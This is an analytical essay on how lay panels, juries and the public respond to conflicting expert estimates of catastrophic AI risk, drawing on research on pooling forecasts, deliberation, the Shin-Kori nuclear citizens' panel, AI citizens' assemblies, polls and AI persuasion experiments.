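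In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurance professionals to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Sometimes the insurers had a definite probability, sometimes a range on which the expert groups agreed, and sometimes precise estimates that conflicted. They charged more when given a range or conflicting estimates than when given a definite probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts conflicted than when they agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less. An AI catastrophe is more like a hurricane than a house fire, because a single event can cause enormous losses, so open conflict between experts would probably make a lay panel more cautious than an agreed range would.

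Conflict aversion has some logic, because if two experts give precise estimates that are far apart, at least one of them is badly wrong and doesn't know it. But an organizer could exploit it by having the experts negotiate a joint range before the hearing, which would make them look more credible without adding any knowledge. A joint range could even lose information. Estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 20% produce the same range as estimates of 0.01%, 15% and 20%, although the median is 1% in the first case and 15% in the second.

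### Three ways to make one number

A panel that wants to apply the decision rule needs a single probability. The plain average (arithmetic mean) of the three estimates was 7%, and the middle value (median) was 1%. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds are about 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.25, and the cube root of their product is

(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.25)^(1/3) = 0.0063, or a probability of about 0.63%.

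The next table keeps the benefit at $1 billion and compares two possible losses.

| Method | Combined estimate | Loss of $49 billion (threshold 2%) | Loss of $124 billion (threshold 0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Median | 1.0% | Approve | Refuse |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.63% | Approve | Approve |

The experts and their evidence are the same in every row, so whoever picks the method may also be picking the verdict.

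Averaging also gives some witnesses a reason to exaggerate. If the pessimist raised his estimate from 20% to 80%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 7% to 27%. If the optimist lowered hers from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.63% to 0.14%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were. The median would stay the same in all these cases, but it would also fail to reflect something important that an honest expert at either end had learned.

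Research on combining forecasts does not favor a single method. Clemen and Winkler, reviewing the field in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (1999), found that simple averages perform well and that complicated methods often fail to beat them. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues got better results on geopolitical questions by taking the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and then moving the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense when each forecaster holds different evidence, but the three experts in the hearing have all seen the same test results. Squaring their combined odds, which is one way to make the adjustment, would turn 0.63% into 0.004%, lower than even the optimist's estimate.

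The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same answer whether a panel updates each expert's estimate on new evidence and then combines them, or combines them first and then updates. For the earlier test result, which is eight times as likely if the model will cause a catastrophe, that answer is 4.8%. The arithmetic mean gives 25% if the panel updates first and 38% if it combines first. Both orders give 38%, though, if the panel also gives more weight to the experts who found the result less surprising, as Bayes' rule requires.

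The arithmetic mean has an advantage when risks are added together. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% through cyberattack and 9% through a biological weapon, a second expert reverses the two figures, and both agree that the two catastrophes cannot happen together. Each expert's total is 10%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each route and keeps the total at 10%, while the geometric method gives about 3.1% for each route and a total of 6.1%, which neither expert believes.

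How a panel combines experts' probabilities ought to depend on why the experts disagree. If they are reading the same evidence with random errors, like people guessing the weight of an ox, averaging on the odds scale is sensible because one wild guess shouldn't dominate. If they hold different theories of how AI will develop, and the panel doesn't know which theory is right, the correct calculation is to multiply each estimate by the chance that the expert who gave it is right, then add the results. If those chances are equal, the result is the arithmetic mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of the 22 disagreeing participants suggests that AI experts are closer to the second case.

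Forecasting records cannot confirm this, because researchers compared the methods on questions with known outcomes, most of which concerned events far more common than one in 10,000. Five years without a catastrophe also would not help anyone choose between estimates of 0.63% and 7%.

A panel does not have to give the pessimist a one-in-three chance of being right. If it divides the remaining weight equally between the other two experts, the combined risk reaches the 2% threshold when the pessimist's weight is about 7.7%, or one in thirteen. The panel can therefore ask whether the pessimist is at least that likely to be right. Lay people can debate this question more easily than geometric means, and it keeps the high estimate from deciding the case merely because it is high.

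### Why people think experts disagree

How much weight the pessimist gets will depend on why panellists think the experts disagree. *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) found that people put such disagreement down to incompetence, bias, or the world being complicated and partly random, so that even good experts cannot be sure.

These explanations would lead to different votes. A panellist who suspects incompetence may disregard all three experts and rely on a general feeling about technology. One who suspects bias will look for the least biased witness, using cues that Goldman recommends, such as interests and track records. Only a panellist who accepts that the uncertainty is real has a reason to give weight to all three estimates. In the study of the 22 participants, people on both sides knew the subject and had examined each other's arguments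 at length, but they still disagreed, which makes incompetence a poor explanation for disagreement about AI. Bias is harder to rule out, because both camps had reputations at stake.

People may also be selective about whom they call an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed Americans a scientist with excellent credentials and varied the position he took on issues such as climate change. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when his position suited their cultural values. A panellist who dislikes large technology companies might likewise consider a pessimist about AI risk better qualified than an optimist with an identical CV.

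### One witness for each side

A hearing usually gives each side the same time, which can make a lopsided dispute look even. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* All participants saw how many experts on a panel of economists supported each side of various questions, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Despite having seen the exact counts, those who read the comments thought the economists agreed less, and they were worse at telling the questions with a strong consensus from those without one. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy, even when nearly all of the economists agreed.

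The invented hearing could mislead people in the same way. People who hear three witnesses give 0.01%, 1% and 20% might infer that a third of the profession holds each view, but an organizer could have found one witness for each number even if 95% of the profession put the probability at 1%. A tally of other experts' estimates would help, but Koehler's participants had a tally and the comments still swayed them. A tally also exaggerates how much evidence there is when the experts all rely on one argument.

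Reporting only the majority view is also risky, because it can hide how much experts disagree. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty describes a group of American geneticists who advised on the dangers of radiation in the 1950s. They differed widely about the likely genetic damage, and worried that the public would stop trusting them if it found out. They wanted to speak with authority, which conflicted with their duty to report how much they disagreed.

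A summary of experts' AI risk estimates can unintentionally hide their disagreement. A panel that heard only that the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% would not learn that the mean was 16.2%. If its threshold were 10%, the panel would have reason to approve based on the median but to refuse based on the mean. The researchers whose high estimates raised the mean might be badly wrong, but the panel could not judge that without knowing about them.

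## Does group deliberation correct individual errors or amplify them?

Most of the experiments so far tested people one at a time, but a panel talks before it votes. Discussion can help, because members may pool facts that only some of them noticed and point out one another's mistakes. It can also do harm, because when most members lean the same way, they often lean further that way after talking, which psychologists call group polarization.

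### One person who can do the sum

In the experiments on claims with several steps, fewer than one person in ten multiplied the probabilities. Suppose that exactly one in ten would. The chance that a panel of 12 includes at least one such person is

1 − 0.9^12 = 0.72, or 72%.

If one member who multiplies can always convince the others, the panel will get the calculation right 72% of the time. But if the panel adopts its initial majority view, at least seven members must multiply, and the chance of that is about one in 20,000.

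Jury research suggests that correct members often fail to convince the rest, at least on points of law. The psychologists Bornstein and Greene report in *Jury Decision Making* that jurors commonly get fewer than half the answers right when tested on their understanding of the judge's instructions. Occasionally a juror who understands the instructions explains them to the others, but more often deliberation leaves the misunderstandings in place. Juries are better at remembering the evidence, because one member can supply what another has forgotten.

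The view that most jurors hold at the start becomes the verdict in about 90% of trials. Majorities can prevail without bullying anyone, since they often have the stronger evidence, and Bornstein and Greene cite research in which jurors in the minority gave way only once the arguments had persuaded them. Still, a panel that starts with a shared mistake is unlikely to correct it.

A numerate panellist might be better at correcting the others' errors than a juror who understands the law, because the others can check a multiplication, but direct evidence on this is lacking. In an AI hearing, the harder question would usually be whether the expert was right to give each step a probability of 0.5, which the panel could not settle by arithmetic.

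Lay people can learn facts during a long process. When South Korea consulted citizens about spent nuclear fuel, the share of correct answers to questions on energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. The participants had also read materials and listened to experts, so their discussions with one another may explain little of the increase.

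### Why a group moves further than its members

Polarization can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose there are nine equally strong arguments about an AI model, six suggesting that it is dangerous and three that it is safe. Each argument for danger doubles the odds and each argument for safety halves them. Every panellist starts from a 1% risk and arrives knowing two of the arguments for danger and one of those for safety, which brings the estimate to 2%. Hearing all nine during the discussion multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 2^6 ÷ 2^3 = 8, and everyone's estimate rises to 7.5%.

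The panel was right to move further in the direction it already leaned, but it would have been wrong if the six arguments for danger were versions of one argument. Together they would then have doubled the odds only once, and the correct estimate would have been about 0.25%. That is below the 2% threshold in the invented hearing, while 7.5% is far above it. A panel can mistake repetition for independent confirmation, as it can when ten experts rely on one paper.

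People also polarize for social reasons, such as wanting to seem at least as concerned as everyone else. An observer who sees only the change in a panel's vote can't tell these causes apart.

### Mock juries that set punitive damages

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied punitive damages, the money a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment on top of compensation. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed over 500 mock juries of about six. Members recorded their judgements before deliberating, and the researchers compared each jury's verdict with the median of its members' judgements.

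The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had wanted before deliberating, a result known as the severity shift. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the one the most punitive member had wanted beforehand. If deliberation only averaged out individual quirks, the awards should have stayed close to the medians.

On a rating scale, deliberation raised the ratings of juries that began by favouring severe punishment and lowered the ratings of those that began by favouring mild punishment, which is ordinary polarization. Sunstein and colleagues explain the one-way rise in dollar awards by a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which people find arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. A juror who wants to punish a large company can say that a small sum won't hurt it, and a juror who wants a smaller award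 has no equally easy reply.

Deliberation also made the awards less predictable than individual jurors' dollar figures, which were already erratic. For an AI developer, this would mean the choice of panel could matter as much as the evidence.

### Would a panel on AI become more cautious?

There are reasons to expect something like the severity shift. A panellist who argues for caution can point to the lives at stake, while a colleague who says the risk is small may seem callous. The scale may add to the effect, because a group whose median estimate is 1% has far more room to move up than down, just as a dollar award has a floor at zero and no ceiling. Even a small shift, from 1% to just over 2%, would change the decision in the invented hearing.

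Bornstein and Greene describe a leniency effect in which criminal juries favour the defendant more often than individual jurors do. They attribute it to discussion of the standard of proof. A juror who wants to acquit needs only to raise a reasonable doubt, which is easier than removing every one.

The direction of the shift on an AI panel may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, any unanswered worry helps the members who want to refuse, whereas gaps in the opponents' case help those who want to approve if the opponents must prove danger. Vivid benefits could also reverse the shift, because a panellist who describes the patients a medical model would save is also arguing for saving lives. If most members begin by thinking the subject is science fiction, polarization would make them more dismissive.

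No experiment directly supports any of this for AI. The mock juries were punishing companies for harm that had already happened, not estimating probabilities.

### Shin-Kori: 471 citizens and two nuclear reactors

South Korea provides the best real case, because ordinary citizens there heard experts on both sides before deciding about a technology with a small chance of disaster. President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 having pledged to phase out nuclear power. He halted construction of two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) recounts that, after an outcry, he handed the decision to a citizens' panel and promised to follow its verdict.

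According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, a nine-member committee surveyed about 20,000 people and invited 500 of those who volunteered, balancing the group by sex, age and existing opinion about the reactors. The process lasted 33 days, and 471 participants stayed to the final vote. They spent most of that time studying at home. Each side wrote a chapter of their 70-page sourcebook, and half of the copies had those two chapters in reverse order. A panel of nuclear experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the rest of the arguments. Participants also had 11 video lectures, and experts from both sides answered their questions.

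The panel then met for three days. In each of four sessions, the two camps presented their cases, groups of nine or ten discussed them for an hour, and each group asked each side one question. One session covered only safety and the environment. Many participants complained that they had too little time to talk. In a group of ten, an hour allows six minutes per person, and the groups spent part of the hour agreeing on their questions.

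In the end, 59.5% (about 280 people) voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% (about 191) voted to abandon them. Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it, and construction resumed. He also said that no more new plants would be built, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. But by January 2026 a later government was considering new reactors again, and Asia Business Daily reported that it was consulting the public through two policy forums and an automated telephone survey of 3,000 people.

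### What changed people's minds

Much of the movement came from people who had been undecided. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation on Shin-Gori*, compared surveys from the start and end of the three-day meeting. The number of undecided participants fell from about 130 to about 13, and most of those who made up their minds chose to resume construction. The three work at a graduate school run by the nuclear industry, but independent accounts also describe a shift toward resuming construction. Because the roughly 117 people who reached a decision in those three days outnumbered the winning margin of 89, the result would have been reversed if they had mostly chosen the other side.

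This doesn't look like simple polarization, because undecided people had no opinion to amplify. There were signs of polarization elsewhere on the panel, though. *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning during the process deepened political divides over the issue. But the committee's chairman said that many participants in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*).

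The participants still worried about safety. They gave it an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, the highest of any factor, and 53.2% wanted the country to use less nuclear power in the long run. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, suggests that they chose to finish the two reactors because the country couldn't switch to renewable energy immediately. The committee similarly said that stable electricity supply was one of the main reasons participants gave, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. In terms of the decision rule, the participants thought refusing to finish the reactors would have serious drawbacks.

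The $1.4 billion already spent may also have influenced them. That money is gone whatever a panel decides, so it isn't itself a reason to continue, although finishing now costs less than starting from nothing because of it, and that is a good reason. A developer at an AI hearing would be in the same position, having already paid to train the model.

In the Shin-Kori deliberation, several hundred lay people worked through a frightening technical question and reached a result that the government accepted. The case doesn't show whether deliberation improved their grasp of the risk. A person could rate the importance of safety 7 out of 7 and still be wrong about the chance of a meltdown by a factor of 1,000.

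It is also uncertain whether deliberation caused the change. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?*, James Fishkin, the political scientist who created this type of poll, recommended using a control group. Participedia doesn't mention one, and academics were debating the reactors on national television at the same time. People who thought the process was fair were more likely to change their opinions, according to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process*, but some may have judged it fair because they liked the conclusion they reached.

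A similar exercise in Japan in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, moved opinion in the opposite direction, away from nuclear power. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that support for using no nuclear power rose from 32.6% to 41.1% after participants received background materials, and to 46.7% after they had met. The two results don't contradict each other, because the Japanese participants were choosing a long-term energy goal and the Koreans were deciding about two half-built reactors. Together, they are evidence that deliberation doesn't always shift people's caution about dangerous technology in the same direction.

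### Citizens' panels on AI

Several citizens' panels have now discussed digital technology, but none of the four below had catastrophic AI risk as a set topic.

| Panel | Members | Main question | Who chose the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | What should society and politicians do about AI? | Not disclosed in the final report |
| Brussels jury | About 20 | How should an AI system share out electricity in a shortage? | A hired organizer, in agreement with the researchers |
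| European Commission, 2023 | 150 | What should guide "desirable and fair virtual worlds"? | The organizers |
| Belgian EU presidency, 2024 | 60 | How should AI develop in Europe? | The organizers |

The Swiss assembly met for four days in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force against cybercrime. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that 63% of 734 residents surveyed before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the participants chose their own five main issues, and this wasn't one of them. The closest they came was a request in the preamble to limit AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

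By the end of the assembly, participants viewed AI more favourably on average. Better information may have calmed exaggerated fears, but the choice of speakers may also have influenced them. The main lecturer, Marcel Salathé, belonged to the AI research centre that organized and helped to fund the assembly, and the other named speakers were two politicians and a representative of another organization. Participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is reassuring about the tone, but they could not easily have noticed arguments that nobody presented to them.

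The Brussels jury had a narrower task. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes how residents were asked to imagine an AI system that decides which households get electricity during a shortage. The jurors ranked households and values, and set conditions for the system's use. Some choices could be life-or-death for people who depend on medical equipment, but the jurors were deciding how to share out a known harm, not judging how likely an unprecedented one was. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped design the jury, concluded that its format had narrowed the problem jurors could discuss.

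The harshest criticism concerns the two European panels, one on virtual worlds in 2023 and one on AI in 2024. The first was part of the European Commission's series of European Citizens' Panels, and the second was a separate Belgian project. Petit and Oleart attended every session of both, and their *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) argues that the organizers steered the panels towards existing policy. Both panels asked how a technology should develop, which left no room to answer that it shouldn't. At the virtual worlds panel, the organizers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without presenting another view. The AI panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, while critical groups working on digital rights and labour were absent.

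Petit and Oleart are open critics of this kind of panel, and they had no differently run panel for comparison, so the participants might have reached similar conclusions with other speakers. But their account of how the organizers chose experts is hard to dismiss. During the early sessions of the AI panel, the organizers became concerned that participants were too critical of AI, and they changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" opinion.

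At Shin-Kori, the rival camps wrote their own chapters and presented their own cases, so the organizers had less power of this kind. In the invented hearing, that power could decide the outcome. If the organizer thought the panel seemed too worried after the first day and replaced the pessimist with a second expert who estimated 1%, the average of the three estimates would fall from 7% to about 0.7%, and the panel would approve the model.

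## What does the public believe about catastrophic AI risk, and what changes minds?

Some members of a lay panel would already expect AI to end in disaster. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name AI.

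This makes it hard to know what people mean when they tell a pollster that extinction is likely. Some may expect it in the distant future, or think voters can't do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They are campaigners looking for more effective messages, but their explanation fits the poll.

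Some poll answers are hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least one respondent in ten must have given both answers. AI could conceivably destroy humanity without being smarter than people, but many respondents probably never compared the two answers.

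### What the pollster asks

Small differences in wording change what a poll measures. In October 2025 the Australian polling company Roy Morgan asked 1,413 adults whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades". A quarter said yes, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% could truthfully say yes, so the result doesn't mean a quarter of Australians expect extinction. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race. That question measures worry, and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

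Poll answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI first. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that raises awareness of these risks, asks people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who writes AI or something similar, such as "robots". About 7% of Americans did so in an early round, according to the research organization Rethink Priorities, and 34% in a later one. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead gave 1,128 Americans a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and 34% chose climate change.

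A list can introduce people to dangers they had never considered and would not have named in answer to an open question. Neither format measures how likely people think a danger is, because someone can name AI as a possible cause of extinction and still think the chance is one in a million.

### 2% or one in 30 million

Asking for a probability directly creates another problem, because the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Alongside the 2022 forecasting tournament, researchers surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped to run the tournament, says the researchers later asked the same people again. This time they gave the probabilities of some rare events, such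 as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million.

The second estimate is about 600,000 times lower than the first, although the respondents had learned nothing new about AI. The researchers had changed both the examples and the answer format, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. When they later removed the smallest probabilities from the examples, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to express it.

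People can also give a high number when they mean a low one. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and suggested about 15%. If a panellist also gave 15% as an optimistic answer, an organizer applying the decision rule would count it as a vote to refuse.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll on the chance that very advanced AI would cause "humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". The median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%. People gave substantially lower answers when they chose from buttons showing ranges, perhaps because the options "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common answer was near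 1%, but the median was near 15%.

Answers of 50% need particular care. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues traced a surplus of these answers to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Showing people a numbered scale made the problem smaller. Suppose 70 people in a group of 100 think a risk is 5%, and the other 30 have no idea and say 50%. The group's mean is

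(0.7 × 5%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 18.5%,

which is more than three times what anybody with an opinion believes. The median is still 5%, but it would jump to 50% if more than half of the group had no idea.

Experts' numbers can mislead in a similar way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can mean great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It sounds to everybody else like a plane that crashes on one flight in ten. A panel should therefore ask an expert whether 10% comes from an analysis or means that nobody knows.

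### What risk would people accept?

A few surveys ask how much risk people would tolerate. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority by 50 years, to reduce the risk from 5% to 0.5%.

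If the only thing that mattered were years of life, refusing a 1% risk would be much too cautious. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, who have an average of 40 years left. It would cost 320 billion years of life, while 20 extra years each would add 160 billion. The decision rule then gives a threshold of

160 / (160 + 320) = one third,

even before counting the benefit to the climate. People who refuse at 1% may be responding to ingredients of dread that can reasonably affect a threshold, such as the danger to future generations or the lack of consent. But some may simply have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits.

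Noetel also reports that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight. He compares this with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. The size of the gap depends on whether the risk of flying is measured per flight or over a lifetime. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a crash. Karger gives the same 2% and 12% for an event in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, so even the lower forecast implies a risk of at least 0.2% for an average person, which is still 200 times the risk from a lifetime of flying.

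But respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as flying may have meant "very safe" rather than any particular number. By coincidence, one in 30 million is also the public's median estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 follow-up survey. Taken literally, that estimate would mean AI roughly meets the standard for a single flight, while the same people's earlier estimate of 2% would mean it misses the standard by a factor of 600,000.

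Other forecasts are also above the 1% that half of the Australians rejected. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of this. But all these figures cover the whole technology for the rest of the century, so we can't tell from the Australians' answers whether they would approve a single model with a risk of 0.01%.

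### An evening at Harvard

Some people's estimates can change within about an hour. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

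In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip", to 60–80%.

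| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The medians overstate the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The evening shifted the group's mean about as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 would.

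The differences between the rows could mean that people were learning, since newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and experts had presumably considered them already. But the table would look much the same if the arguments were bad and newcomers were simply easier to persuade. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which is a lot after an hour with one advocate. The expert result deserves little weight because only two experts changed their answers.

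Unlike a randomly selected panel, this audience had chosen to attend, and its average estimate beforehand was already about three times the average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the question twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Forty people who completed the first survey could not be matched to a second one, and if unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the results would look too favourable to Soares. He also had an interest in the result because he co-wrote both the study and the book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure.

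### Hearing the other side

At the Harvard event, the moderator presented the counterarguments, and no opposing expert spoke. AI Impacts' poll suggests this could matter. In its first round, people read an argument for AI risk with counterarguments listed underneath, and 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change theirs. In the main round of 500 people, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Because these were separate rounds, people were not randomly assigned to read one side or both.

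In the main round, each person read one of 11 arguments, so about 45 people read each argument. One was a deliberately irrelevant control about AI's potential to contribute substantially to music production. People found it about as compelling as the real arguments, which suggests that the ratings were very noisy.

The argument from expert opinion, which included the claim that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", did worst at raising estimates. A reader of the post suggested that people had moved towards this figure from higher starting points, which is plausible because the average estimate was 24%. An expert who tries to alarm a panel by putting the risk at 5% could therefore reassure many of its members. This is only a possibility to test, though, because each argument was tried on so few people.

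Critics of extinction warnings worry that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, and participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

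This is good evidence about how people respond to headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. But a legislature or panel has limited time, and an afternoon spent on extinction leaves less time for discrimination or job losses, even if everyone stays equally worried about them.

### When an AI does the persuading

Panellists may want to ask an AI system to explain the testimony. If its maker has instructed it to persuade them, it will be an unusually effective advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with a person or an AI model, and rate it again. The debaters among the human persuaders had reached at least the semifinals of a major international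 competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13.9 points |

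The AI models' main advantage seems to have been the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

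An assistant could give a panellist 37 reasons to approve a model, all drawn from one company report. This is the same problem as having ten experts who rely on one argument. The applicant might also have built the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little protection to a panel that votes a day or two after its members consult an AI system. But the models in these experiments were trying to persuade people about ordinary policies. A system that answers a neutral question about a safety test might have much less influence on opinions about catastrophe.

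### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have asked lay people to decide whether to deploy an AI system after hearing experts give conflicting estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Respondents to the Australian survey answered questions about acceptable risk but heard no opposing experts, and the Harvard audience heard an argument that AI is dangerous but had no decision to make. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to different persuaders but measured opinions on other subjects.

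Researchers could easily run a simple version by showing everyone the same description of a model and its benefits, then randomly varying the testimony. One group would hear three experts all estimate the risk at 1%, and another would hear estimates of 0.01%, 1% and 20%. Participants would then estimate the risk themselves, state the highest risk they would accept, and vote on whether to approve the model. The researchers could see which of these answers changed when the experts disagreed. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%.

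Testing panels that deliberate would take far more participants, because each panel produces only one verdict. Detecting the same difference would take about 390 panels in each of the two groups. With 12 members per panel, that is more than 9,000 people, about three times as many as Sunstein and colleagues recruited for their mock juries on punitive damages.

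## What has happened when catastrophic-risk claims reached a court?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how lay people weigh expert testimony about AI catastrophe. Trials come closest, because they put experts in front of ordinary people and require a decision, but no jury appears to have decided how likely such a catastrophe is. Several courts have faced claims that AI, or earlier a particle collider, could destroy humanity, though the outcomes have mostly depended on other issues.

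### What a judge lets jurors hear

Before an expert can testify to a jury in an American federal court, the judge must find under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 that the witness is qualified and that the opinion is relevant and reliable. The leading case on reliability is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the expert's method, and suggested questions such as whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

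The question about error rates can be answered for a fingerprint examiner, who can be tested on a thousand pairs of prints from known sources. Nobody can test a forecaster of AI catastrophes this way, and the other questions are hardly easier to answer. Researchers can review one another's reasoning, but they disagree about the conclusion.

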